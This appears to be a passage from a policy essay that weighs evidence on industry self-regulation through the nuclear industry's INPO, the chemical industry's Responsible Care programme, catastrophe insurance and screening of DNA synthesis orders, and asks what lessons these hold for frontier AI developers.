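On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to help make the control room more professional. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to management without result, then went to the NRC. Witnesses interviewed for the company's internal investigation said that operators played video games and fought with rubber bands, and that on one occasion everyone in the control room was asleep.

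INPO had correctly diagnosed a management problem more than two years before the shutdown, but it had also raised the plant's score less than five months before. The General Electric engineers, not INPO, revealed the sleeping. The October inspectors had come close to discovering it, since they blamed many of the plant's mishaps on poor supervision of its operators.

The shutdown gave the company a much stronger reason to listen. The campaign group TMIA cites a newspaper report that replacement electricity was costing the company an extra $5 million a month. At the chief executive's request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on recovery. Even so, the company sent its recovery plan to the NRC without properly reviewing it with the panel, and continued to blame the plant rather than head office. INPO gave the plant its worst score again that autumn. When INPO asked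 to see the evidence from the internal investigation, the company refused at first and agreed only after Pate had insisted at length.

Pate went further in his letter to the board committee than a private evaluation normally would. He blamed the corporate leadership for the plant's problems and noted that plant staff had lost their jobs while nobody at head office appeared to have been held to account. He separately asked the chief executive to share the letter with the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. The company replied that the letter contained no new substantive issues, but accepted full responsibility for its inadequate response to earlier warnings. It had already hired 29 people from outside and was looking for an outsider to lead its nuclear business.

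That search had begun before the letter arrived, so Pate's intervention cannot have caused it. Because the NRC was deciding when the plant could restart, nobody can cleanly separate the influence of the two bodies in the final months. The earlier period is easier to interpret. Between 1984 and 1987, low scores, private meetings and the disapproval of other utilities did not produce the necessary changes. Neither did the NRC's criticism until it came with an order to shut the plant down.

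### What the figures can prove

US reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in 1980 and more than 90 percent by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal. *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 1996) gives industry figures for 1995. The median plant could produce 82.6 percent of its maximum output, excluding losses beyond its managers' control, and unplanned automatic shutdowns had fallen by almost 90 percent since 1980. By the end of 2024, the median plant's figure was above 93 percent, and workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents were near record lows.

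Progress has been less steady recently. Automatic shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO wants to halve the number of events that could lead to something more serious from its 2021 level. Its chapter in the NRC report, dated January 2025, calls the goal "challenging", but Place said a year later that the industry had beaten each annual target.

Most of these numbers measure reliability, which is related to safety but not the same. A plant that keeps shutting down unexpectedly has something wrong with it, but one that runs smoothly may still be unprepared for a flood. Serious accidents matter most, but they are too rare to show how much INPO has reduced the risk. The United States has had none since 1979, but before INPO existed it had only one that was bad enough to transform the industry.

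*The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998), a master's thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, comes closest to measuring INPO's own effect. Khan built a computer model of how information moves between INPO and the industry, then linked it to an existing model of a nuclear utility. Camacho reports that the combined model produced fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, even where INPO had acted for safety rather than efficiency. The model shows how shared lessons could produce such gains, but it cannot establish how much of the real improvement came from INPO. Its results depend on the links Khan built into it, and Khan had no comparable group of American plants outside INPO to check them against.

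Over the same period, the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience with their machines. PNNL, a US government laboratory, attributes the rise in output up to the late 1990s to plant modifications, better maintenance and operation, and more attention to training. It gives INPO part of the credit.

Ownership also mattered. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) describes research by Davis and Wolfram, who found dramatic gains in output at US plants that were sold off and then operated in competitive electricity markets. Plants that stayed with regulated or government-owned utilities improved less. Both groups belonged to INPO, so membership cannot explain the difference. It could still have helped both, and the overall record is consistent with a substantial contribution from INPO, but nobody has measured its size.

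### Why the newcomers hesitate

INPO's complete membership now faces its first serious test in decades, because dozens of companies, many started by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor. Nine were taking part in an Energy Department pilot programme when Camacho wrote in April 2026, but only one of them, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. The supplier programme had 11 reactor vendors in all, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with another seven companies.

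Most of these companies have no plant to inspect, and supplier status differs from the full membership that utilities hold, so they aren't strictly defectors. Oklo said it hoped to join the supplier programme as early as this year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy told Camacho that they might take part in INPO's programmes but made no commitment.

Their reluctance has several causes. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work at the NRC, said that companies trying to make a profit question anything that does not directly contribute to it, and that newcomers have not yet seen INPO make a plant more reliable. An adviser to Aalo said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not decided how to oversee very small commercial reactors, and questioned how well INPO's model would fit them. Place acknowledged to Gallier that developers also want to protect their designs, and said INPO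 was drawing up confidentiality agreements so that it could talk to them.

The usual link to the regulator is also weaker in the pilot, because the Energy Department authorises those reactors. A developer applying for a traditional NRC licence has to meet the NRC's training rule, which gives it a reason to deal with INPO. Place said INPO's role in the pilot was still unclear.

Established utilities founded INPO because an accident at one plant could damage them all. An accident at a startup's small reactor could do the same, however well they run their own plants. Yet the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less, which its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies partly by the industry's strong safety culture. If INPO's good results become a reason to weaken the NRC, self-regulation will lose some of the support that helped produce those results. Peach Bottom shows the risk, because the utility there put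 up with bad scores for years and changed course only after the regulator had closed the plant.

### Could AI developers inspect each other?

Ellis's talk, subtitled "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?", listed four ways nuclear power differs from other industries. The industry had a single transforming accident. Its utilities served separate regions and competed little, used essentially identical technology, and had few secrets or worries about intellectual property. Ellis noted that medicine, oil refining and oil exploration had looked into copying INPO. The co-chair of the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill said that any such body for offshore drilling would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

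Frontier developers differ from the old utilities on all four counts. No AI accident has yet convinced them that one developer's failure would hurt them all. They compete for the same customers worldwide and may see a rival's failure as an opportunity. Their models have much in common, but the methods for building and testing them change so fast that an inspection standard could be out of date within a year or two.

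Secrecy may be the hardest obstacle. INPO depends on engineers from one company spending weeks inside another, and an AI developer that let a competitor's researchers do the same would reveal a great deal about its unreleased models and training methods. An AI inspectorate would probably have to hire its own staff or rely on embedded evaluators. It would then lose some of the benefit of INPO's inspectors, who do the same job as the people they inspect and take new ideas back to their own companies.

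Competition may matter less than Ellis's list suggests. Some US utilities now compete with each other but still share safety information through INPO, while keeping details such as power market data to themselves. AI developers could similarly share reports of dangerous failures and keep the methods behind new capabilities private, although the two will sometimes be hard to separate.

The nuclear startups resemble AI developers more closely than the old utilities do. They have new and varied designs, intellectual property to protect and investors to satisfy, and they were not operating plants at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Most of those in the pilot have so far stayed out of INPO, even though it has 47 years of experience and a strong reputation in their industry. An AI body would have to attract members without that experience or reputation.

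### Insurance as a substitute for a shared accident

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests insurance as another route. Insurers sometimes act like private regulators by inspecting customers, charging more for greater risk, requiring precautions, paying for safety research or refusing cover. But insurance also makes customers less careful because someone else will pay for the damage, which economists call moral hazard. Trout asks when the regulatory effect is larger than the moral hazard.

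Suppose a developer has assets of 10 and each year runs a 10 percent risk of causing an accident that would cost 60. A precaution costing 2 a year would cut the risk to 5 percent. This would save society an average of 3 a year (5 percent of 60), so the precaution is worthwhile. But the developer can lose only the 10 it owns, so it would save an average of just 0.5 a year and has no reason to spend 2.

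| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to society | 6 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Expected cost to an uninsured developer | 1 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 |
| Cost to an insured developer, if the premium follows the risk | 6 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Cost to an insured developer, if the premium is a flat 6 | 6 | 6 + 2 = 8 |

When a developer is fully insured at a premium that depends on its risk, taking the precaution saves it money. With a flat premium, the developer skips the precaution, which is an example of moral hazard. To set premiums by risk, the insurer has to know how careful each customer is, and nuclear insurers learn this partly from INPO's inspections. Developers might not buy such insurance voluntarily, because in the table an uninsured developer expects to lose only 1 a year, while an insured one pays at least 5.

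Trout concludes that insurers could make the most difference with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the customer, because market pressure is weak there and people tend to underestimate such risks. For frontier AI, Trout proposes a single specialised insurer that would cover a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by the developers it insures. Because they would pay for one another's accidents, each would have a financial reason to care how the others behave, as nuclear utilities realised they had after Three Mile Island.

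Trout does not expect this to happen without a legal requirement to insure. The law would have to focus narrowly on catastrophic losses rather than routine ones. It would also have to rule out pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover, because they add no independent check. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

A mutual would avoid some of the obstacles on Ellis's list. Developers would have a common interest before any disaster, and they could show their secrets to the insurer's inspectors instead of to each other. Pricing would be much harder than in the example, because AI has no long record of catastrophic losses for estimating the risk. Insurers also have a mixed history. Trout's survey of earlier research includes some insurers that charged too little to win customers and others that encouraged box-ticking. A single insurer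 would at least have no competitors to undercut, but it could cover only losses it was able to pay, which leaves out the most extreme disasters that people fear from AI.

The legal requirement to carry insurance would bring in reluctant customers. It would also let an insurer force a developer to stop operating by withdrawing its cover, a power INPO never had over Philadelphia Electric.

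## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a chemical release from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Investors also marked down the shares of other chemical companies, as Lenox (2003) recounts in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*. King and Lenox (2000) write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the industry's reputation was already poor. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful producer could do little about this alone.

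Chemical companies responded with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted a version, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) launched it in 1989 and required every member to take part. The association's roughly 180 members made most of the country's chemicals by volume, but most chemical companies did not belong to it. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, every operator belonged to INPO.

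### What members promised

Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of the products, and emergency planning with neighbours. They specified practices but no results. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but gave no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices.

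Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. At first, only a hired consultant saw individual companies' results (Nash 2002, *Industry Codes of Practice*). Members had no deadline until 1996, when the association's board gave them until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place. The board also began passing the names of slow companies to a committee that urged them to do more. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did, and one board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

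From 1994, a company could ask for an outside review. The reviewers were managers from other chemical companies and at least one person from the local community. They checked whether the company had, for example, a written plan for a transport accident, but not whether the plan would work. The company owned the reviewers' report and decided who could read it. About half of the member companies had gone through a review by July 2000.

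A trade association has reasons to be lenient with its members. It depends on their dues, and a company that feels too much pressure can leave, as some reportedly did. The association also has few legal ways to punish members. Lenox mentions New England lobstermen who cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfishes, but chemical companies cannot legally destroy a rival's property, and antitrust law forbids them to jointly boycott a rival.

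### Did members pollute less?

Researchers could answer this question because, since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whether or not they belong to a programme such as Responsible Care. Testing AI developers' promises in the same way would require comparable records for companies inside and outside the agreement.

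King and Lenox used these reports for 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, based on the smallest accidental spill that triggers emergency action under federal law. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

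In 1990, companies were more likely to be members if their plants polluted more than predicted, they operated in dirtier branches of the industry, they were large, or business students recognised their names or brands. King and Lenox therefore adjusted for all these characteristics when they compared the progress of members and non-members.

After the adjustment, members improved more slowly than comparable non-members. The difference in annual improvement was about 0.045 times the typical spread in emissions between similar plants, which is small but statistically significant.

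King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time, a stricter method that removes any permanent differences between companies. The estimate for members was still negative but no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left in those years, so there were few changes in membership from which to estimate an effect. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that membership slowed progress, and more confident that it did not speed progress up.

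The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more to improve companies outside it, perhaps by turning critics' attention towards them. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully, which could weaken the study's findings.

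Adjusting for visible characteristics does not account for every reason a company might join. A company that finds it unusually hard to clean up may join in the hope of learning from others, and would then improve slowly even if the programme helped. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. They also distrusted some of the earlier data on output, because a plant whose production had fallen by 20 percent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

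Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's method relies on companies joining Responsible Care as a whole while each plant pollutes separately. If local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, Dow has to do that work anyway, which makes Responsible Care cheaper to join. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant too, but the pressure in New Jersey does not directly change what the Louisiana plant emits. The researchers could therefore use conditions at a company's other plants to predict membership, and then check whether predicted membership went with lower pollution. Economists call such a predictor an instrumental variable. The results would be misleading if cleaning up one plant made it cheaper to clean up the others, but the researchers' statistical checks found no sign of this.

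For a sample that included companies with only one plant, they used other predictors, including whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

The 2013 version covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to a statistically equivalent plant outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of cuts. Membership also raised pollution relative to plant size by 15.1 percent.

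An earlier draft, with 2,735 plants, shows how much the estimate depends on the sample and method. In a simple comparison, members' plants emitted about 20 percent more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than other plants. Correcting for companies' reasons for joining shrank the gap to between 3 and 5 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. The draft's plausible effects ranged from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. The published version's precise figure therefore makes the harm look more certain than it is. The absence of a benefit is much better supported, since two teams using different methods found none.

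### Why a cheap badge attracts polluters

Most of the 20 percent gap in the draft came from which companies joined. Lenox explains that heavy polluters might want to join because membership works as a kind of insurance. After an accident, a company can tell a court that it followed the same practices as its respected competitors, and heavy polluters are more likely to need that defence.

Suppose dues and paperwork cost any company 2, and the badge is worth 4 to a polluter that fears lawsuits and protests but only 1 to a clean company. The polluter would gain 2 by joining and the clean company would lose 1, so only the polluter joins. This is adverse selection, in which an offer mainly attracts the people or companies that the one making it least wants.

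Now suppose that inspectors hold every member to a real standard, which costs the polluter another 5 and the clean company nothing extra. Outsiders then have more reason to believe the badge, so it is worth 2 more to any company that holds it. The polluter would now lose 1 by joining (6 − 7) and the clean company would gain 1 (3 − 2), so inspection reverses which of them has reason to join.

A badge awarded without checks can also make members more careless after they join, which is the same moral hazard that insurers face. In Askell and colleagues' table, such a badge raises c, the reward for cutting corners.

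Some companies joined for better reasons. The industry's bad reputation hurts a producer as large and well known as Du Pont so much that the company may benefit from improving it even if others free ride. Lenox argues that enough such companies can keep a programme going, which may explain how Responsible Care survived for years with so many weak members.

King and Lenox add that the members shared a reputation, which an association can protect by changing how people see the industry instead of what it emits. Fishermen can't protect their stocks by changing how people see them. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King describes the fishermen of Port Lincoln in Australia, who agreed to catch less lobster and bluefin tuna. Their profits rose, their costs fell and the stocks stayed healthier. Each fisherman depended directly on the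 condition of the fishery, which a biologist monitored for the state government.

Accidents may be more like the fishery than emissions are, because a company that has an accident pays for much of the damage. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* puts losses from accidents in the US chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Their later study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), covered 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership reduced accidents. To correct for companies' reasons for joining, they used regulators' pressure over pollution, which affects whether a company joins but should not affect how often a particular plant has accidents.

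The same two economists credit Responsible Care with making plants safer during the years it failed to reduce pollution. A programme without penalties can apparently still help where members already have their own strong reasons to improve.

### After certification became compulsory

In 2002 the industry answered the criticism by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of accidents at chemical plants.

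King says that the association also changed the programme's leadership and designed a system for disciplining and helping companies that fell short. He reports in the Tuck School of Business article that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. Other research he describes found that Responsible Care had raised the share prices of chemical companies by making the public less worried about them.

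King was one of the programme's leading critics, which makes his approval more persuasive, though he also credits his own research with helping to bring about the reforms. His evidence has little bearing on compulsory certification. The article on management systems appeared in 2005, the year the requirement took effect, so its data must come from before then. Higher share prices show that investors thought better of the industry, which could happen without any fall in pollution. New codes, new leadership and a disciplinary system also arrived at around the same time, so even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to outside auditors alone.

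### How other voluntary programmes compare

Nash found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had environmental codes, and most of those seven represented industries the public distrusted. She compares four of the codes in detail, as they stood around 2000.

| Code | Must members adopt it? | Outside checks | Toughest penalty in use |
|---|---|---|---|
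| Responsible Care (chemical makers) | Yes | Optional | Telling other members who is behind |
| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distributors) | Yes | Compulsory | Expulsion |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (forest and paper companies) | Yes | Optional | Expulsion |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textile makers) | No | None | Peer pressure at most |

The chemical distributors, which buy chemicals from manufacturers and deliver them to customers, went furthest. In 1995 their association expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier. In 1998 it voted to have auditors visit every member, and it expelled nine more companies for refusing the visits. By April 2000 auditors had made more than 120 visits and told three companies to correct their systems and be audited again.

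Antitrust law evidently did not prevent an association from expelling companies that refused inspection. In *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, Pitofsky objects to schemes meant to shut out innovative rivals or restrict competition, and says clear and fair procedures help prevent abuse. The manufacturers' association might therefore have been able to act more firmly than it did.

Distributors adopted a stricter code largely because of their suppliers. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products, and a manufacturer could stop supplying a distributor that did badly. Distributors grew tired of a separate audit by every supplier and preferred a single audit that all suppliers would accept. Some manufacturers wanted more, and eighteen paid for inspections of what distributors actually did, such as how they unloaded hazardous chemicals from trucks.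 Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies impose them on the businesses they trade with. But when she wrote, nobody had measured whether the distributors' stricter code reduced harm to the environment.

Lenox and Nash compared four associations' programmes in 2003, and Lenox concludes that such schemes are only as effective as their explicit penalties. State penalties seem to matter as well. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) found that organisations with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves. They conclude that self-regulation can build on an organisation's willingness to behave well but cannot replace enforcement that deters bad behaviour.

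Governments run voluntary programmes too. More than 1,200 companies joined the EPA's 33/50 programme and pledged to cut 17 toxic pollutants by more than the law required (Innes and Sam, 2008). Mexico's Clean Industry programme offered a more tangible reward, because companies with a certificate could delay inspections and possible fines (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011).

Researchers disagree about how well such programmes work. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that found them quite effective and others that found them useless or even harmful. Part of the difficulty in judging them is that not all programmes suffer from adverse selection. *What Drives Voluntary Eco-Certification in Mexico?* notes that some programmes in industrialised countries mainly attract plants that are already fairly clean and want credit for past investments. Simply comparing members with non-members would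 make such a programme look more effective than it is, just as it made Responsible Care look less effective.

Two conditions recur in this research: impartial checks and real consequences for members that fail them. King adds a place where members can negotiate new rules as circumstances change. The evidence that self-regulation fails without the first two conditions is stronger than the evidence that it works with them. Responsible Care had neither in the 1990s and did not reduce members' pollution. INPO had both and a good record, but it also had a regulator's backing, and there were no comparable plants outside it to judge it against. The distributors' association had both, but there is no measurement of the results.

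### The case for sharing know-how

Defenders of self-regulation say it can move faster than law. *Self-Regulation*, from the free-market think tank CEI, argues that government commands do not suit rapidly changing technology. Each Responsible Care code gave companies about 15 practices they could use immediately, and the association ran many workshops on how to apply them.

Nash summarises a study in which researchers interviewed staff at 16 medium-sized member companies in 1995. Some said Responsible Care had done little except make them document what they already did, while others called it a whole new way of thinking. But all 16 companies had begun to audit the safety of the firms that transported their chemicals, and several had trained their distributors. Members therefore passed knowledge and pressure on to businesses that had never joined. The pollution studies would have missed most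 of this because they counted emissions from chemical plants, not spills on the road.

It is less clear whether the knowledge reached the members that needed it most. King and Lenox cite an earlier study of 16 facilities in which information flowed more easily among the more advanced companies. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found in their draft that membership had a more favourable effect on plants that had polluted more in the past. They think shared methods or pressure from other members may have helped those plants.

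In their work on ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that requires outside audits, Potoski and Prakash distinguish two reasons why a company might break environmental rules. Some companies don't know what the rules require, and better management systems can help them. Others break the rules knowingly, and Potoski and Prakash expect the audits to restrain them. In the 1990s, Responsible Care offered a lot of help to companies that did not know how to improve, but it put little pressure on those that did not want to.

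## DNA makers that screen their customers' orders

Biologists often buy DNA from companies that build it to a sequence the customer sends. Most sequences are of no use to a terrorist, but a few come from dangerous viruses or carry the instructions for toxins, and could help someone build a pathogen. The risk became hard to ignore in 2002, when scientists in New York State made working poliovirus from synthetic material, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

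A seller can check for such sequences before it makes anything. But checking costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a seller that doesn't check can be cheaper and faster. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, call this a free-rider problem and add that the laxest sellers limit how much protection everyone else's screening provides. Screening has also become a heavier burden, because DNA keeps getting cheaper while doubtful orders still need expert review.

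### A quarrel over standards

In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* had a short piece of smallpox DNA posted to a house in London. Scientists had advised him on how to keep the hazard as low as possible. His article reported that many companies did not screen their orders, or did not always do so. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on common practices.

The DNA makers also wanted a say in any future law. In 2004 Congress had made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law's definition of the virus was so broad that it arguably included the harmless relative used as a vaccine, and DNA makers worried that an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a crime. But the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

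A second group, started by five German companies, then drafted a code under which a human expert would examine suspicious orders. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper and faster alternative that would check orders automatically against a list, with no expert involved. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics objected that the automatic check was weaker than the screening many companies already did, and by September its backers had withdrawn it.

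In November the same two companies joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol required expert review after all. At least on paper, the companies had settled on the stricter of the competing standards instead of racing to the bottom.

### What members agree to do

Members of the IGSC compare every order with a database of regulated pathogens and with large public collections of genetic sequences. If the software finds a worrying match, an expert decides whether to accept the order, refuse it or investigate the customer further.

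The member also checks who is buying. Customers give their institution, address and contact details, and the company looks for their names on government lists. Anyone ordering DNA from a regulated pathogen has to explain what it is for, and since 2017 members have promised to supply such DNA only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research. The rest of the protocol covers refusing and reporting orders, obeying export and pathogen laws, and keeping records for eight years.

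The IGSC has grown well beyond its founding members. By April 2017 the University of Edinburgh's Genome Foundry, the Korean company Bioneer and a branch of China's BGI had joined, according to BioSpace's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Adds New Global Members To Advance Biosecurity Objectives* (2017). EBRC, an American engineering biology consortium, counted 23 members in *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Applicants must show that they can screen orders, but EBRC noted that the IGSC did not require them to be tested again. INPO, by contrast, inspects the same nuclear plants repeatedly.

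### A market share from 2009

Writers on biosecurity often say the IGSC has 80 percent of the market. The figure comes from the founding announcement, which appears in Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (24 November 2009). It put the five founders' share of global gene synthesis capacity at about 80 percent, "according to the companies". The trade magazine GEN wrote that the five produced 80 percent of all synthesised genes, which turned an estimate of capacity into a claim about output.

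In January 2018 the IGSC said that it had grown to represent about 80 percent, in a press release carried in SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy* (2018). Its five founders had claimed the same share by themselves eight years earlier. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* later gave "roughly 80% of the industry". The share could have stayed level if companies outside the IGSC grew as fast as its membership, but the round figure seems more likely to have been repeated than measured again, since it stayed the same for years while the members changed. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the think tank AEI, makes the safer claim that the IGSC represents "the majority" of world capacity.

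Even an accurate figure for capacity would reveal little about how many sellers screen. Zakaria and colleagues cite a map of more than 700 known providers worldwide, of which only 69, less than a tenth, have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without advertising it, but researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the companies they used. Zakaria and colleagues attribute this mostly to cost and a lack of rules, not opposition to screening.

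### Why the last few sellers matter so much

Some harms fall in proportion to the number of companies that act to reduce them. If 80 percent of equally dirty factories stop releasing a chemical, 80 percent of the pollution disappears, even if the rest keep releasing it. Responsible Care failed to make its members cut pollution faster, but any real cut by a member would have reduced the total.

Other harms depend on the weakest participant. A single delivery of dangerous DNA to the wrong person may be enough to cause harm, and a buyer whom one company refuses can try another. Suppose eight of ten sellers screen perfectly and the other two don't screen at all. A malicious buyer who tries three sellers at random fails only if all three screen, and the chance of that is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47 percent.

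| Sellers that screen, out of ten | Reduction in a proportional harm | Chance of stopping the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 8% |
| 8 | 80% | 47% |
| 9 | 90% | 70% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

If eight of ten DNA makers already screen orders, persuading the last two to screen adds more protection than the first eight did. The first eight provide no protection at all against a buyer who keeps trying sellers until one accepts the order. Preventing this kind of harm may therefore require the whole industry to screen.

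Reporting refused orders changes the result considerably. Suppose sellers report every refusal, and the police stop the buyer before the next attempt half the time. Eight careful sellers would then stop even the most persistent buyer about 64 percent of the time, because each attempt carries a risk. This works only if the buyer can't tell which sellers are lax, since a buyer who knew would go straight to one of them.

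Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the funder Sentinel Bio, include both ideas in their goals for 2030. They want more than 80 percent of companies to screen, and enough secrecy that a malicious buyer can't easily find companies that might let an order through. This target is far more demanding than the IGSC's 80 percent because it measures the share of companies, not capacity. They also want 90 percent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

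The arithmetic is too pessimistic if getting the DNA is only one of several difficult steps. Some biosecurity specialists stress that building a working pathogen takes skills that don't come with the DNA, and a few regard screening as largely for show because laboratories already have their own oversight. Zakaria and colleagues treat screening as one imperfect layer of protection among several. They would rather bring many more sellers up to a basic standard than demand the best methods from everyone at once, because that might drive poorer sellers away altogether.

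Frontier AI can cause both kinds of harm. If five of six developers stop their chatbots from giving bad medical advice, most of the people who would have received it are better off. But if one developer releases a model that can help design a pathogen, the risk exists even if the other five don't.

### Do the sellers really screen?

In May 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported a test in which 36 of 38 companies supplied material that the researchers thought adequate screening would have stopped. Twelve of the 13 IGSC members supplied it, as did 24 of the 25 other companies, so membership made no visible difference in this small sample.

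The IGSC called the test misleading. According to Epstein and colleagues, it replied that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that its members had screened both the orders and the customer correctly. Zakaria and colleagues, however, describe the buyer as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. The disagreement matters because a company may properly sell to a well-known laboratory something it ought to refuse a stranger. Either way, a single test cannot establish how often sellers fail in ordinary business.

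Kane and Parker's interviews with 18 providers, published the same year, gave more mixed results. The companies treated every order as suspect until it had passed their checks, but the checks varied in sensitivity and in how companies monitored them. Kane and Parker blamed this variation on the lack of standardised oversight.

In October 2025, a team that included Microsoft and two DNA makers reported that some screening programs missed dangerous sequences. The team helped develop an update, and in a second test the software flagged all but 3 percent of the malicious orders. The companies' cooperation is encouraging because it let them fix a shared weakness, much as nuclear operators do when they report equipment failures to INPO. However, the software can only catch dangerous orders placed with sellers that use it.

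### Why companies asked for regulation

A DNA maker might want to be regulated because a competitor that skips screening may win the orders it turns down. Jason Gammack, the chief executive of Ansa Biotechnologies, makes this argument in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, which describes the present arrangement as largely an honour system. Gammack wants a single federal standard, audits, and consequences for companies that ignore the standard.

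In Askell and colleagues' table, such a rule would lower c, the reward for cutting corners while others are careful. It would also raise b, because a careful company would lose fewer orders to rivals that skip the checks.

Sellers also share a reputation. Epstein and colleagues say that everyone in the industry knows a disaster traced to synthetic DNA would hurt future sales. DNA makers have learned this without an accident of their own, unlike nuclear operators, who learned it from Three Mile Island. Following common rules might also help a company defend itself in court, much as membership of Responsible Care could.

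In June 2026, American DNA makers joined scientists and security experts in an open letter calling for compulsory screening and record-keeping. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The rules would bind the DNA makers that signed but not the AI companies, which therefore gave up little by signing.

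Large companies may also have a self-interested motive. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage. A big company can spread the cost of compliance over more orders than a small competitor can. Mehta and Hopkins think clear public standards and a competitive market in screening services would reduce that risk. SecureDNA and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) already help by offering free software, and the co-authors of Zakaria's paper include people from both organisations.

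### From advice to a condition of funding

The US Department of Health and Human Services first issued screening guidance in 2010. It had no legal force, and some companies thought it weaker than the screening they already did. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute nevertheless found that voluntary compliance was widespread. It also pointed out that scientists with federal grants bought so much of the DNA sold in the United States that the government could put strong pressure on sellers by telling grantees which companies to buy from.

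The government took nine years to act on that idea. After President Biden issued an executive order on AI, the White House science office (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). From 26 April 2025, federally funded researchers would have to buy only from providers that followed the framework. Providers would attest to their own compliance, because the agencies responsible for standards and tests had not finished developing them.

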